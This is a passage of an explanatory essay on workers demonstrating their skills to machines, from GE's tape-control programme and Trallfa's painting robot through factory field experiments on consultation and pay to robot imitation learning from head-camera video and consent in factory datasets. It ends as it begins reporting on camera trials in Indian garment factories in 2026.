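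GE and the union never agreed on whether the programme worked. The union cited figures from the programme's manager, Austin De Groat, showing a net saving of $190,000 by 1970. In 1974, after the programme had expanded to about sixty workers and some bonuses had risen to 16%, one manager estimated that it was costing $800,000 a year. The company said that machine use had not improved, but it still measured use by the share of time under tape control. R. D. Grimes, a General Motors executive who visited in 1972, reported less scrap and rework and called the programme a profitable investment. He added that GE could not prove the savings because it had no firm starting figures, which the union had asked for before the programme began.

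GE brought back the foremen in 1974, ended the programme in 1975 and had phased out the bonuses by 1979. Noble concludes that the programme covered its costs and that senior managers stopped it to protect their authority. The first claim is hard to check because the figures are missing. The second claim has better support, since the company said repeatedly that it could not manage the area and worried that other workers would want the same terms. One former participant complained that GE had learned from the men on the floor how to use the machines and kept the gains. The operators at Lynn had shared what they knew in exchange for a temporary bonus, under an agreement that either side could cancel.

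### Fewer production jobs, with union members protected

From the 1970s, computers built into the machines replaced much of the older tape equipment, a change known as computer numerical control, or CNC. To estimate its effects, Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2022), in *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*, compared American industries by the kinds of machine tool they used at the start. Some kinds later moved to CNC much more than others, so industries that had relied heavily on them were more exposed, whatever their managers went on to decide. A simple comparison of firms that bought CNC with firms that did not would mix up the effect of the machines with the reasons for buying them, such as growth or an existing plan to cut staff.

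Between 1970 and 2010, the more exposed industries produced more per worker and employed fewer production workers. In places with many exposed jobs, workers moved from metalworking into other kinds of manufacturing, and some went back to school to retrain. Boustan and colleagues also found that union members were shielded from the job losses. Seniority rules and union contracts could explain this, since they make it harder to dismiss current workers, though they do less for young people the plant would otherwise have hired.

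The effect on total employment is less settled. An earlier version of the study, *Automation After the Assembly Line*, found that total employment rose in exposed industries because gains for college-educated workers exceeded losses among less-educated ones. The later versions, including the 2025 journal article, which covers 1970 to 2007, emphasise the fall in production jobs. Shop-floor workers lose in both accounts, which means that the displacement effect outweighed the productivity effect for them within these industries. Because the study compares industries, it cannot show how many jobs cheaper metal parts created elsewhere.

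Manufacturers did all this without recording machinists. Refusing to demonstrate their work would not have protected machinists if an engineer could reconstruct it from a drawing.

### The robot that learned from a painter

Managers did accept demonstration in some circumstances. The first industrial robots, the American Unimates, worked by record-playback. A worker guided the arm through a job such as spot welding, and the robot repeated it. General Motors bought the first one in 1961. Noble explains that a robot arm's movements were much harder to describe mathematically than a machine tool's, so demonstration was the practical choice.

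Painting suited the method especially well. In the mid-1960s Trallfa, a wheelbarrow maker in Bryne, south-western Norway, could not find enough workers for its paint shop. One of its engineers, Ole Molaug, developed a hydraulic robot that was painting wheelbarrows in the factory by 1967. To teach it, a painter held the spray gun at the end of the arm and painted one wheelbarrow in the usual way. Sensors in the joints recorded the gun's path and when the painter opened and closed it, and the robot then repeated the movements and the spraying. Trallfa began selling the robots in 1969, and an early customer, the Swedish company Gustavsberg, used one to enamel bathtubs.

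An engineer can calculate a cutter's path from a drawing of the finished part, but a drawing of a wheelbarrow doesn't show how to spray it. The painter judges how far away to hold the gun, how fast to sweep it and how much each stroke should overlap the last, so that the paint covers the corners without running. Engineers in the 1960s had no good way to calculate where the paint droplets would settle. A spray gun can also stray by a millimetre and still leave an acceptable coat, whereas the same error would ruin an engine part. And since the gun never touches the work, the robot did not have to respond to changing forces, which is a harder problem for today's robots that learn from demonstrations.

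Very little is known about what happened to the painters. Trallfa was short of labour, so its first robots may have filled vacancies without displacing anyone. Spray painters also breathed solvent fumes, and some may have been glad to leave the booth. But recording gave them little work. If a painter took two minutes to record the painting of one wheelbarrow and the robot then painted 10,000 of them, the recording would replace about 333 hours of painting. The factory needs the painter again when the product or the paint changes, so a firm with many short runs would keep more of its painters than one making the same wheelbarrow all year.

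### A union that hired its own researchers

The Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union wanted its members to have a say before such machines arrived. In 1971 it began a project with Kristen Nygaard, a computer scientist at the Norwegian Computing Center and co-inventor of the programming language Simula. Public research money paid for much of the work. Until then, researchers studying factory computing had mostly worked for management, and union officials who disliked a new system often lacked the technical knowledge to propose changes.

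At first the researchers planned to study the technology and write reports for the union. They soon decided that reports would change little, and began to count as results only what the union or its local branches did because of the project. Workers at several plants formed study groups, examined their employers' planning and control systems, and drew up demands. Nygaard and a colleague, Olav Terje Bergo, wrote teaching material for them. Workers were again contributing their knowledge of the job, but this time their own organisation collected it and decided how to use it.

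Local agreements on new technology followed, starting in 1974. In 1975 the national union federation and the main employers' federation signed a general agreement on computer-based systems. It required employers to tell workers' representatives about planned systems early enough for the representatives to influence the decision, and in language that people without technical training could understand. Workers could elect a representative, who became known as a data steward, to deal with new technology. The Working Environment Act of 1977 gave employees a legal right to take part in designing the systems that planned and controlled their work.

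Under such an agreement, GE would have had to tell its machinists about record-playback once it planned to use the system in the plant. But the Norwegian rights were harder to use in small firms, because a local union needed people with the time and training to exercise them. They also gave workers no general veto. A Norwegian employer that had informed the union and listened to its objections could still install the machine, whereas German employers need their works council's consent for some technology.

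## Field experiments on consultation and pay in factories

At NUMMI and at Lynn, managers changed job security, supervision and pay at roughly the same time, so it is hard to say which change made workers cooperate. In a field experiment, researchers try to separate such causes by treating some workers or firms differently from others in an otherwise ordinary workplace and comparing the results. An experiment at an American pyjama factory in the 1940s tested whether workers resist a new method less when they help to plan it. More than sixty years later, economists in Pakistan tested whether paying workers to learn a new method reduces their resistance. Two more recent trials, in Indian garment factories and at a Chinese carmaker, gave workers a way to criticise their jobs or their managers.

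### Changing jobs at Harwood

The Harwood company made pyjamas in the small town of Marion, Virginia. Most of its workers there were women with no previous factory experience, and it paid them by the piece. Alfred Marrow, who ran the company, had trained as a psychologist, and in 1939 he invited the social psychologist Kurt Lewin to advise on low output and high turnover. Lewin's students then ran experiments at the factory for years.

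Managers often changed a job or moved workers to a new one. Output then dropped, and some workers complained or quit. Lester Coch, the personnel manager, and John French, a former student of Lewin's, wanted to know whether workers would adapt faster if they helped plan the change. They reported the results in *Overcoming Resistance to Change* (1948).

Coch and French made small changes to the jobs of several groups and set new piece rates. Managers called 18 hand pressers into the office, told them competition made the new job and rate necessary, and took questions. A group of 13 folders heard a fuller explanation and chose representatives, who helped design the job and set the rate. In two groups of examiners, who trimmed loose threads and checked seams, every worker helped design the job and set the rate.

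| Workers | Say in the change | Output afterwards | Quits in the first 40 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 pressers | None | Fell by about 20% and did not recover | 3 |
| 13 folders | Through representatives | Returned to its old level in about two weeks | 0 |
| 15 examiners, in groups of 8 and 7 | Direct | Dipped on the first day, then rose to about 14% above its old level | 0 |

The pressers also quarrelled with their supervisor and with the engineer responsible for the new method, held back output, and filed grievances about the rate. Coch and French wrote that the rate was checked and found to be slightly generous. After 32 days, managers broke up the group and scattered its members around the factory.

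Two and a half months later, managers brought 13 of the pressers back together for another pressing job of similar difficulty and gave them all a direct say. They soon reached the expected output. This is the study's best evidence because the same people responded differently when managers treated them differently, though by then they had also learned what could happen to a group that held back.

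### What else differed between the groups

Coch and French did not assign workers to groups at random. Desmond and Wilson (2018) point out in *Democracy and worker representation in the management of change* that Lewin had already written about the pressers, the workers who got no say. The pressers kept to a limit of 50 units and turned on a colleague who exceeded it. After managers split up the group, that colleague reached 92. So the pressers were already known to restrict output, much as Roy's workmates did.

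The changes to the jobs differed too. The pressers had to stack finished pyjamas in a box instead of on a flat piece of card, which took longer, while the examiners had fewer threads to trim. The engineers adjusted the time allowed for both jobs, but workers may find it easier to drop a step than to learn a new one.

The quits are also weak evidence on their own. If three of these 46 workers would have left whatever managers did, all three would have been pressers by chance about one time in nineteen. Even that figure overstates the strength of the evidence, because people who work side by side influence each other, and one angry presser could have persuaded two friends to leave.

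Bartlem and Locke, in *The Coch and French Study* (1981), argued that the study could not show that participation itself had made the difference. The groups with a say also got a more convincing explanation of why costs had to fall, and they saw how the new rate was set. The pressers, who had no say, knew only that someone in an office had changed their job and its rate. Bartlem and Locke suggested that the workers with a say may simply have thought their rate was fairer. If this explanation is right, an employer might get much of the benefit without planning meetings, by setting a fair rate and letting workers check it.

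The explanation may have misled the workers. Managers showed the groups that had a say two similar garments and told them that the one made in 1946 had sold for twice as much as the one made in 1947. Desmond and Wilson found no sign of a general fall in prices, and American consumer prices rose by 17% between June 1946 and March 1947. That rise doesn't rule out a collapse in the price of one style of pyjamas, but a union official could have asked to see the sales figures.

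The International Ladies' Garment Workers' Union gained the right to negotiate piece rates at Harwood in an agreement signed on December 31, 1946. The experiment probably began in June 1947. William Gomberg, who headed the union's engineering department, said the union did not know about it. Marrow called this improbable but admitted that the company had not announced the experiment.

Some workers walked out around the time of the experiment. Gomberg blamed growing tension after the dispute over rates, and Marrow blamed a quarrel inside the union. Desmond and Wilson also cite Michael Rose, who said the strikers included members of the experimental groups. If Rose was right, the cooperation that Coch and French measured may have ended soon after they measured it.

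Even the examiners could discuss only how to do the new job. Kristiansen and Bloch-Poulsen (2017), in *Participation and Social Engineering in Early Organizational Action Research*, conclude that management and the researchers set the goal of higher efficiency, and that workers could influence the means. They also ask whether anyone could have declined to take part, which the original reports don't make clear. Coch and French therefore tested a fairly narrow kind of consultation. An employer who introduced head cameras this way would ask tailors where the strap should go, but not whether they should wear the camera.

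### Weaker results on repetition

In an earlier experiment at Harwood, Alex Bavelas asked a group of workers to vote on its own target, and its output rose from 75 units an hour to 87 within five days. Groups that only discussed output barely improved. French had already tried to reproduce these findings, but got what he called "very different" results. According to Desmond and Wilson, he blamed the difficulty of learning to lead democratically, and said that his results improved as his skill did. His explanation may be true, but it is hard to test because almost any failure could be blamed on a lack of skill.

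French then tested the idea in Norway with Joachim Israel and Dagfinn Ås. *An Experiment on Participation in a Norwegian Factory* (1960) describes nine groups of four workers in a footwear factory that was introducing new products. Some groups helped to decide matters such as who would do which task and how to organise the training. Their output was no higher than the other groups'. Their relations with management improved somewhat, but mainly among workers who thought such participation was legitimate.

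The three researchers suggested that the decisions they had let workers take part in had little to do with output, and that the groups had their own ideas about how much to produce. Norwegian workers were also used to dealing with management through their union, which knew about the experiment. A meeting with the boss about who did which task may have seemed less of a privilege to them than to workers in Virginia.

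The Norwegian result fits Bartlem and Locke's explanation quite well. At Harwood, workers with a say had helped set their piece rate, while those in Norway mostly discussed other things. But the two factories differed in many ways, and nine small groups are too few to detect a modest effect. Testing the explanation would require giving workers a say over the rate while holding everything else constant, which neither experiment did.

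### The football die that cutters did not want

Economists tested the effect of money more directly in Sialkot, a Pakistani city with a large football industry. A standard football has 20 hexagonal panels and 12 pentagonal ones. A cutter places a metal die on a sheet of artificial leather, and a press drives the die through the sheet. Regular pentagons, unlike hexagons, don't fit together without gaps, so cutting them leaves scraps between the panels.

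Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017), in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, designed a die that cut the pentagons in an offset pattern, with smaller gaps between them. A sheet that had yielded about 250 pentagons now yielded about 272, so each pentagon used 8% less material. In 2012, the team gave the die to 35 firms, chosen at random from 132, and showed them how to use it. The other firms received either cash or nothing.

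Nearly every firm stood to gain, but after 15 months only five of the 35 had used the die to make more than 1,000 balls. The research network J-PAL notes in its summary *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* that manager and employee ability, firm size and ball quality did not explain which firms adopted it. With so few adopters, though, only a very strong pattern would have shown up.

Atkin and colleagues suspected that the way firms paid their cutters discouraged them from using the new die. Most cutters earned a piece rate, so they gained nothing by saving material, and the die slowed them down, at least at first.

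An example with invented prices and wages shows how the owner's and cutter's interests differed. Suppose a firm makes 10,000 balls a month, which takes 120,000 pentagons. It needs 480 sheets with the old die and about 441 with the new one. If a sheet costs $5, the owner saves about $195 every month. Suppose also that one cutter does this work and earns $150 a month. If the new die makes him 10% slower for three months, he loses $15 a month, or $45 in all. After that, his earnings return to $150 a month, but he gets no share of the owner's savings.

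The owner could give the cutter the missing $45 and still be $540 better off after three months. But the owner first has to believe that the die works, and the cutter knows the most about it. A cutter who says the die is useless may be telling the truth or protecting his $45. The owner can't easily tell which, and may leave the die unused. In a survey of firms that had not adopted the die, more than half the owners who answered gave their cutters' unwillingness as the main reason.

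One of the largest firms in the city did adopt the die and bought more than thirty. Unusually, it paid its cutters a monthly salary, so working more slowly did not reduce their pay. The explanation predicts this, but a large firm may have had other reasons to adopt, such as better technical staff.

### A month's pay for a demonstration

In 2013, Atkin and colleagues tested the explanation on the 31 of the original 35 firms that were still in business. They reminded every firm about the die and its benefits. In about half, chosen at random, they also explained the conflict of interest to the owner and offered a bonus to one cutter and one printer (the worker who puts the designs on the panels). The bonus was roughly a month's earnings. To collect all of it, the worker had to use the new technology competently in front of the owner.

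Each half contained 13 firms that had not yet adopted the die. Of the 13 offered the bonus, eight accepted the offer and five adopted the die. None of the 13 firms in the other half adopted it. If the offer had made no difference and five firms had been about to adopt anyway, the chance of all five being in the bonus half would have been about one in fifty.

In the invented example, a $150 bonus covers the cutter's $45 loss and leaves him $105 ahead. The bonus also gives the owner better information, because a cutter who has used the die successfully in front of him can no longer say that it does not work. If the owner had paid the bonus himself, plus $120 to the printer, the savings on material would have repaid him in about six weeks.

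Owners had not offered their cutters a bonus for the new tool, perhaps because they did not realise that the cutters had a reason to mislead them. Changing how a firm pays people can also be awkward, since a cutter who receives a bonus for one new tool may expect one for the next. The experiment avoided these difficulties because outsiders explained the problem and paid the bonus.

The result is also harder to interpret because the firms with the bonus got a conversation about incentives, compensation for the cutter and a demonstration by their own employee, and any of the three could have mattered. Five of the 13 firms turned down free money for their workers, and three accepted the offer but did not adopt. Five adopters are enough to show that the offer probably worked, but too few to estimate reliably how well it would work elsewhere.

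The cutters disliked the tool because it lowered their pay, not because they opposed new technology as such. In five factories, their reluctance ended once someone covered the loss. An employer who blamed ignorance would probably have organised more training, which the firms without the bonus had been offered without result.

### Letting workers complain

The two recent trials tested what happens when workers can tell their employer what they think. The economist Albert Hirschman called this "voice", and argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who can complain are less likely to leave. Neither trial introduced a new machine.

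Achyuta Adhvaryu, Teresa Molina and Anant Nyshadham tested this idea at a large Indian garment manufacturer and published the results in *Expectations, Wage Hikes, and Worker Voice* (2022). Workers had just received an annual pay rise that was smaller than many had expected. The researchers randomly selected some of about 2,000 workers and invited them to fill in an anonymous survey about their working conditions, supervisor and job satisfaction. In the following months, the invited workers were about a fifth less likely to quit than the others and missed fewer days. The effect was greatest among the workers most disappointed by the pay rise.

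The random selection makes this stronger evidence than Coch and French's, since the workers who got the survey should have resembled those who did not. But the survey did not raise anyone's pay. Workers may have stayed because they felt better after complaining, or because they took the survey as a sign that the company would fix things. If they expected improvements that never came, the effect should fade, and a second survey might achieve less. A questionnaire is also much cheaper than a proper raise, so employers could use one to keep underpaid workers without paying them more.

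In *Improving Management through Worker Evaluations* (2022), Jing Cai and Shing-Yi Wang gave workers somewhat more influence by having those in randomly chosen teams at a Chinese car manufacturer evaluate their managers every month. These workers were less likely to leave than workers in the other teams, their teams produced more, and they reported being happier. Cai and Wang attribute this mainly to the managers, who began to treat their workers better once they knew they would be evaluated.

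Under this explanation, the Chinese result is more useful to workers than the Indian one because something in their working day changed. It also helps explain the higher output. A manager who shouts less, or listens when a tool is broken, can make a team more productive without asking it to work harder. However, the trial took place in one company whose senior management had agreed to it. Managers elsewhere might try to find out who had rated them poorly.

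Both trials measured whether workers quit, which is a poor guide to whether they accept a decision, since a worker may stay in a job and still refuse to share a shortcut. Workers in the trials gave opinions of their job or manager but had no power over what the company did next. A tailor who could rate the supervisor handing out head cameras might get a more polite explanation, but would still have no say in who could use the footage.

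### The missing experiment

None of these four experiments had workers train a machine to do their own job, and no published field experiment up to late 2026 appears to have done so. Workers at Harwood were learning a slightly different way to handle pyjamas, and cutters in Sialkot were learning a different way to cut panels. Both groups could expect to keep doing the job afterwards.

A bonus of a month's pay was plenty for a cutter who faced a few slow weeks, but it would be much less attractive to someone who might lose the job altogether. If losing the job would cost a worker a year's pay, then by the reasoning in the earlier calculation of what a recording should cost, a month's pay is too little once the recording adds more than one in twelve to the worker's chance of losing the job.

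An owner in Sialkot needed the cutter to use the die every day, so the owner had a reason to keep him reasonably content. But an employer who already has enough good recordings can break a promise of consultation or better pay at less risk, because the worker has little left to withhold.

Employers would also find it harder to check the effort of workers who train robots. A Sialkot owner could watch a cutter use the die and see the extra pentagons on the bench, but a bad demonstration may look normal on film, and the fault may appear only when the robot fails weeks later. It could then be hard to tell whether the worker, the camera or the software caused the failure.

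A laboratory study suggests that people behave differently when they know they are training a machine. In *The Consequences of AI Training on Human Decision-Making* (2024), Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool had participants respond to offers to split a sum of money. If a participant rejected an offer, neither person got anything. Participants who knew that their choices would train an AI system rejected unfair offers more often, even when only other people would later deal with the system. They seem to have wanted to teach it to be fair. But nobody's job was at stake, and a tailor who expects the machine to take over the sewing may have a different aim in training it.

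In a factory experiment, an employer could tell every sewing line what the footage was for, then offer some lines a month's pay for being filmed, others a written job guarantee, and others nothing. Everyone on a line would need to get the same offer, since they would soon compare. The researchers could count how many workers refused, then train a separate robot on each group's recordings to see which groups had demonstrated the job properly. The hardest part might be finding an employer willing to put the guarantee in writing.

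## How today's robots learn from workers' demonstrations

An employer gains from a demonstration only if software can turn it into robot movements. How well this works depends on the recording equipment and on how many other recordings the software has already learned from. A head camera, for example, misses much of what a robot's own sensors pick up.

### Four ways to record a skill

The oldest method is to guide the robot's arm by hand, as Trallfa's painter did, while sensors record the angle of every joint. Each demonstrator needs a robot, and an industrial arm typically costs tens of thousands of dollars. Fast or two-handed work is also awkward to demonstrate this way, and the person's body can block the camera.

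In teleoperation, the operator steers the robot from a distance with a second arm, a headset or a pair of gloves. The system records the robot's commands, joint positions and camera images. The equipment costs at least as much as for hand-guiding, and the work is slow. *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) reports that a research project called DROID needed 50 people and 12 months to collect 350 hours of data. It also cites an experiment in which people gave 1,400 demonstrations an hour with their own hands but only 135 through a robot.

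A worker can record a demonstration without a robot by doing the job with a hand-held copy of the robot's gripper. The copy records its movements, how far it opens and, if it has a camera, what is in front of it. It has only two stiff fingers, which would make most sewing impossible. A sensor glove leaves the worker's fingers free and records their positions, and some gloves also measure pressure. Commercial recording kits, including the Skill Capture Glove from the robot company Sunday, can cost thousands of dollars, according to *EgoKit* (Yu, Murat and colleagues, 2026).

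Egocentric video is the cheapest way to record demonstrations. Yu and colleagues bought two wrist cameras with mounts, a head strap and a connecting hub for about $151, to use with a phone or headset that a team already owns. Workers can use both hands and their usual tools, and a factory can film hundreds of people at once. But the camera records only images and sometimes head motion, so software has to estimate how the hands moved.

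### Copying, and why small errors add up

Whatever the equipment, the recording becomes a long list of pairs. Each pair has an observation, o, such as a camera image, and an action, a, which is what the demonstrator did next. The robot's control program, known as a policy and written π, takes an observation and gives a probability to each possible action. The symbol θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, often billions of them. So π_θ(a|o) is the probability that the policy, with those numbers, gives to action a after observation o. Basic imitation learning chooses θ to make this average as small as possible:

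(1/N) × Σ −log π_θ(aᵢ|oᵢ)

N is the number of recorded pairs, i labels each pair from 1 to N, and Σ means adding up over all of them. The minus logarithm is a penalty that equals zero if the policy gave the demonstrator's action a 100% chance, 0.69 if it gave it 50%, and 4.6 if it gave it 1%. Training software changes θ a little at a time to lower the average penalty.

Many of the newest systems use flow matching, in which the policy learns to turn random noise into a plausible action. This helps when people do the same job differently, because the policy can produce one of their movements instead of the average. If half the tailors turn a shirt clockwise and half anticlockwise, a program that predicts the average movement will not turn the shirt at all.

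A policy trained this way also copies the demonstrator's pace, and people who steer delicate robot hands tend to move slowly. In *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) sped the robot up by also training a policy on versions of the recordings that skipped frames. The robot tidied a table in about 82 seconds at the demonstrated speed and 40 seconds at the fastest setting, where it succeeded in 18 of 20 trials instead of all 20.

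A policy can match the recordings closely and still fail at the job, because each action changes what the robot observes next. Suppose the gripper lands half a centimetre to one side of a collar. The camera image now differs slightly from anything in the recordings, where the tailor's fingers were in the right place, so the next movement is a worse guess and may take the gripper further off. If a task has 200 steps and each carries a 1% chance of an error the robot cannot recover from, the robot finishes about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). For it to finish 95% of the time, the chance of such an error would have to fall to about 1 in 3,900 per step.

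Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell proposed a standard remedy in 2011. The robot attempts the task, a person supplies the right action for the situations it gets into, and the training software adds these corrections to the data. The data then includes examples of how to recover from errors, which a skilled worker's clean performance seldom contains. In the example, if the robot learns to recover from four out of five errors, the rate of unrecoverable errors falls to 0.2% per step and the robot finishes the task 67% of the time.

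Someone who knows the job therefore has to stay near the robot after the first recordings, which gives that person some leverage while the robot still makes mistakes. Robots may need less of this help in future. *Zeva-Ego* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gave a policy a memory of what its earlier actions had done, and its success rate rose from 58% on the first attempt to 89% by the fourth without further training.

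### From a tailor's head camera to a robot hand

A ten-second clip of a tailor lining up two pieces of a shirt and feeding them into a sewing machine may be discarded in the first step, which removes bad footage. *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) started with about 104,000 hours of video and kept 50,000, cutting stretches where the hands were out of view, the estimated hand position jumped, or almost nothing moved. Selection can matter more than volume. Amirian and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training on unfiltered video of daily life made a robot slightly worse, while training on the best quarter of the same video made it slightly better.

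Next, software tracks the hands by estimating the 3D position of 21 points on each hand in every frame. It also estimates the head's movement and subtracts it, so that a glance at a neighbour does not register as hand movement. These estimates can be wrong because fingers disappear under the cloth and a single camera is poor at judging depth. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* that such errors can carry over into the actions the robot learns.

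The software then converts the hand's movement into a robot's. If the robot has a simple two-fingered gripper, the position of the wrist becomes the position of the gripper, and the distance d between thumb and index fingertip sets how far it opens:

opening = (d − d_closed) / (d_open − d_closed)

If the hand counts as closed when the fingertips are 1 cm apart and open when they are 11 cm apart, a distance of 6 cm gives an opening of 0.5, or half open. This measure leaves out the other three fingers, so it loses the light drag of the fingertips that keeps the two layers of cloth level. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept more of the hand's movement by converting it into the angles of 22 joints in a robot hand. When they used only the wrist's movement, the robot often gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too early.

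In pretraining, the clip is combined with thousands of hours of video from other people, and the policy learns to predict the next hand movements from the image and a short written description. Zheng and colleagues used 20,854 hours from homes, shops, workshops and factories. They then trained the policy on 50 hours of video of people and four hours of robots doing similar tabletop tasks, filmed with matching cameras. Finally, they fine-tuned it on teleoperated demonstrations of the particular task, usually 100.

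The robot data has to supply the information missing from the clip. Video contains no robot commands, and Wang, Wu and colleagues point out that images cannot fully determine forces and contact. The clip shows the cloth staying flat but not how hard the tailor pressed or how the fabric felt. The robot's hand also has different joints and a different surface from the tailor's, so the robot might drop the shirt even if it copied the tailor's movement perfectly.

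### Results in the laboratory

The table gives success rates on real robots in laboratories. *Motus2* (Bi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five tasks that needed fingers, and *HumanEgo* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tried to do without any robot data.

| Study | Tasks | Without human video | With human video | Robot demonstrations of the task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ma, Wang and colleagues | Four, including picking up eggs | 50% | 65% | Yes |
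| Bi and colleagues | Five, including screwing in a bulb | 0% | 51% | Yes |
| Ma, Li and colleagues | Four, with a new tablecloth and lighting | 2.5% | 67.5% | Yes |
| Ma, Li and colleagues | Twenty that the robot had not practised | 20% | 30.5% | No |
| Wang, He and colleagues | Four, including restacking cups | 51% (teleoperation only) | 92.5% | No |

Human video helped in every row, but how much depended on what the software extracted from it. Ma, Wang and colleagues added one kind of information at a time. Video alone raised the success rate from 50% to 52.5%, which is two more successes in 80 trials and could be chance. Adding arm movements brought it to 56.3%, and adding finger movements as well brought it to 65%. Bi and colleagues raised their success rate from 51% to 84% with further training on robot data before the final fine-tuning.

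The 92.5% result is the most striking for anyone worried about being copied, because it took only 30 minutes of video per task. Wang, He and colleagues used hand-tracking research glasses to film people, then painted the human arm out of each image and drew a gripper in its place. Thirty minutes of teleoperation gave 51%, but with a different learning method, so the video doesn't explain the whole difference. Their software also assumes that an object stays fixed relative to the hand once grasped, which is true of a cup or a crank handle but not of a sleeve.

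More hours of video usually help, but each additional hour helps less. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, the average task-completion score, which gives credit for partial progress, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours to 0.71 with 20,000. In simulation, Ma, Li and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in hours added about 4 points to the success rate in familiar scenes and 16 points against new backgrounds. Huang and colleagues, also in simulation, found that 10,000 hours of human video helped about as much as 2,000 hours of robot data.

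Researchers disagree about how much variety matters. When Ma, Li and colleagues compared small collections of equal length, those that covered more tasks and places gave better results. But *Ego4WAM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that at 2,000 and 4,000 hours, concentrating on the 500 most common tasks did better on several measures than spreading the same hours over more tasks. Adding rare tasks also made the robot less precise. A factory that wants a robot for one job may therefore prefer film of similar work to more varied film.

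Video also reduces the number of robot demonstrations needed for each new job. In simulated scenes with new backgrounds, a policy pretrained on 5,000 hours of video did better with five robot demonstrations per task than one without pretraining did with 50. Sun and colleagues found a similar effect with a real robot folding cloth. Twenty robot demonstrations and 500 matching human ones were not enough on their own, but after training on other tasks, the robot succeeded 80% of the time under familiar conditions with the same demonstrations. So footage of workers in one trade can make it cheaper to automate another.

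None of these tests took place on a production line, where a robot has to keep going for a whole shift. The BMW robot succeeded 95% of the time on the last stage of its factory job. At one part a minute, that rate would mean a failure about every twenty minutes. Performance also drops as the range of tasks widens. The system that reached 65% on four laboratory tasks managed 30.6% across fifty simulated ones, the best result among the systems compared.

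### What the people on film agreed to

Egocentric-10K, published by the start-up Build AI, contains 10,000 hours of head-camera video from factories in 192,900 clips. The footage averages 4.68 hours per worker, which implies roughly 2,100 workers. A larger successor, Egocentric-100K, contains 100,405 hours of video of manual labour at much lower resolution. Both carry a licence that lets anyone reuse them, including commercially, so a company can train a robot on the footage without dealing with the workers. Huang and colleagues trained on 4,439 hours of Egocentric-10K. Their description of the dataset, like the one by Amirian and colleagues, covers its length and format but not what the workers were told or whether they agreed.

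HubEgo-100K is a video collection from Hub Labs, a San Francisco company whose staff also wrote the paper about it. In its first release, 12,227 people filmed 10,124 hours of their own work with phones worn on their heads. Manufacturing and assembly make up only 5.4% of the hours, but in a separate count by type of action, sewing accounts for about 1,000 hours. The company says that it paid contributors, without giving the amount, and that each agreed to let the recordings be used to train and evaluate AI and robotics systems. It removed sound, locations and footage in which its software detected other people's faces, but cites no outside ethics review.

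Amirian and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on the recordings "may automate parts of the trades shown". They say contributors agreed to this use, though a plumber could agree to help train robots without expecting them to take over plumbing. Changing one's mind later would achieve little, because Hub Labs allows anyone to copy and adapt the footage, and people who already have it may keep using it.

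*IndEgo* (2025) took more care over consent. It recorded 197 hours of first-person video with 20 participants at an industrial research facility, mainly to develop assistants that guide workers and spot mistakes. The researchers explained the project and their plan to publish, then got written consent from the participants and from people who appeared in the background. This is easier with 20 people than with 2,000, but a factory knows who is on each shift and could ask them too.

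Even a large set of consent forms would leave out many of the people whose movements robots learn from. Ma, Li and colleagues used 50,000 hours of data, about 40,700 of which came from internet videos. The people who made those videos probably never expected them to be used to train a robot.

### The value of one worker's hours

Zheng and colleagues give a formula that helps to estimate what one more hour of video is worth. It relates the policy's error in predicting human hand movements, L, to the amount of video, D:

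L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln(D)

The paper defines D in hours, but that would make the error negative at 20,000 hours, which is impossible. D is probably in thousands of hours, which gives an error of 0.024 at 1,000 hours and 0.015 at 20,000. With either unit, one more hour lowers the error by 0.003 divided by the number of hours already collected. At 20,000 hours, that is 0.00000015, or 0.001% of the remaining error.

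The task scores lead to a similar conclusion. If they also rise logarithmically between 0.30 and 0.71, an extra hour at 20,000 hours adds about 0.0007 points on a scale of 0 to 100. A tailor who wore the camera for 200 hours would add about 0.14 points, and the typical HubEgo contributor, who recorded 21 minutes, about 0.0002. But if the trend continued, another 10,000 hours from thousands of people would add between five and six points.

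One worker's footage therefore has almost no chance of determining whether a general model succeeds. By the earlier reasoning about the price of a recording, a tailor bargaining alone can expect little more than payment for the inconvenience of being recorded.

General footage is also unlikely to automate the tailor's job on its own, since it lacks the force and touch that sewing depends on. Training on it makes the policy a better starting point, but someone still has to demonstrate the job on the robot. Workers who guide or teleoperate a robot at their own station face a much more direct risk than those who wear a head camera. For a simple job with rigid objects, though, the laboratory results suggest that half an hour of carefully made video could be enough.

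These targeted recordings give a skilled worker more bargaining power. Amirian and colleagues cite a study in which 200 demonstrations from one experienced operator trained a robot better than 300 from six people of mixed ability. But the employer does not need the expert for long. In another study they cite, which used hand-held grippers, about 50 demonstrations were enough for each combination of place and object, and more added little. At 40 seconds each, 50 demonstrations take 33 minutes. The BMW robot needed eight hours of recording. An expert who wants a job guarantee in return may therefore have between half an hour and a working day of recording to bargain with, plus any corrections the robot needs afterwards.

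## Head cameras in Indian garment factories, 2026

In March and April 2026, tailors at two garment makers near Delhi sewed with small cameras strapped to their heads. The cameras belonged to Egolab.AI, a start-up that collects first-person video and packages it for companies building robots. The tailors say nobody told them the video was for this purpose.

The trials became public through a video that spread on social media in early April. Arab News' *Viral video sparks worry over Indian workers training their own replacements* (2026) describes at least ten people wearing cameras at their sewing machines while a man walks past and says in Hindi, "Even the timer is on." Local factory owners told Arab News that they did not use such cameras or knew nothing about them.

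Scroll identified the factory as the Gurugram unit of Pearl Global Industries, a multinational with more than 30,000 workers that supplies Zara, Gap and Primark. The other trial took place at Pearl Apparel, an unrelated firm with 500 to 600 workers. The journalist Anumeha Yadav interviewed 20 workers from the two factories for the website openDemocracy, and The Wire republished the investigation.

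### Conflicting explanations and a mango drink

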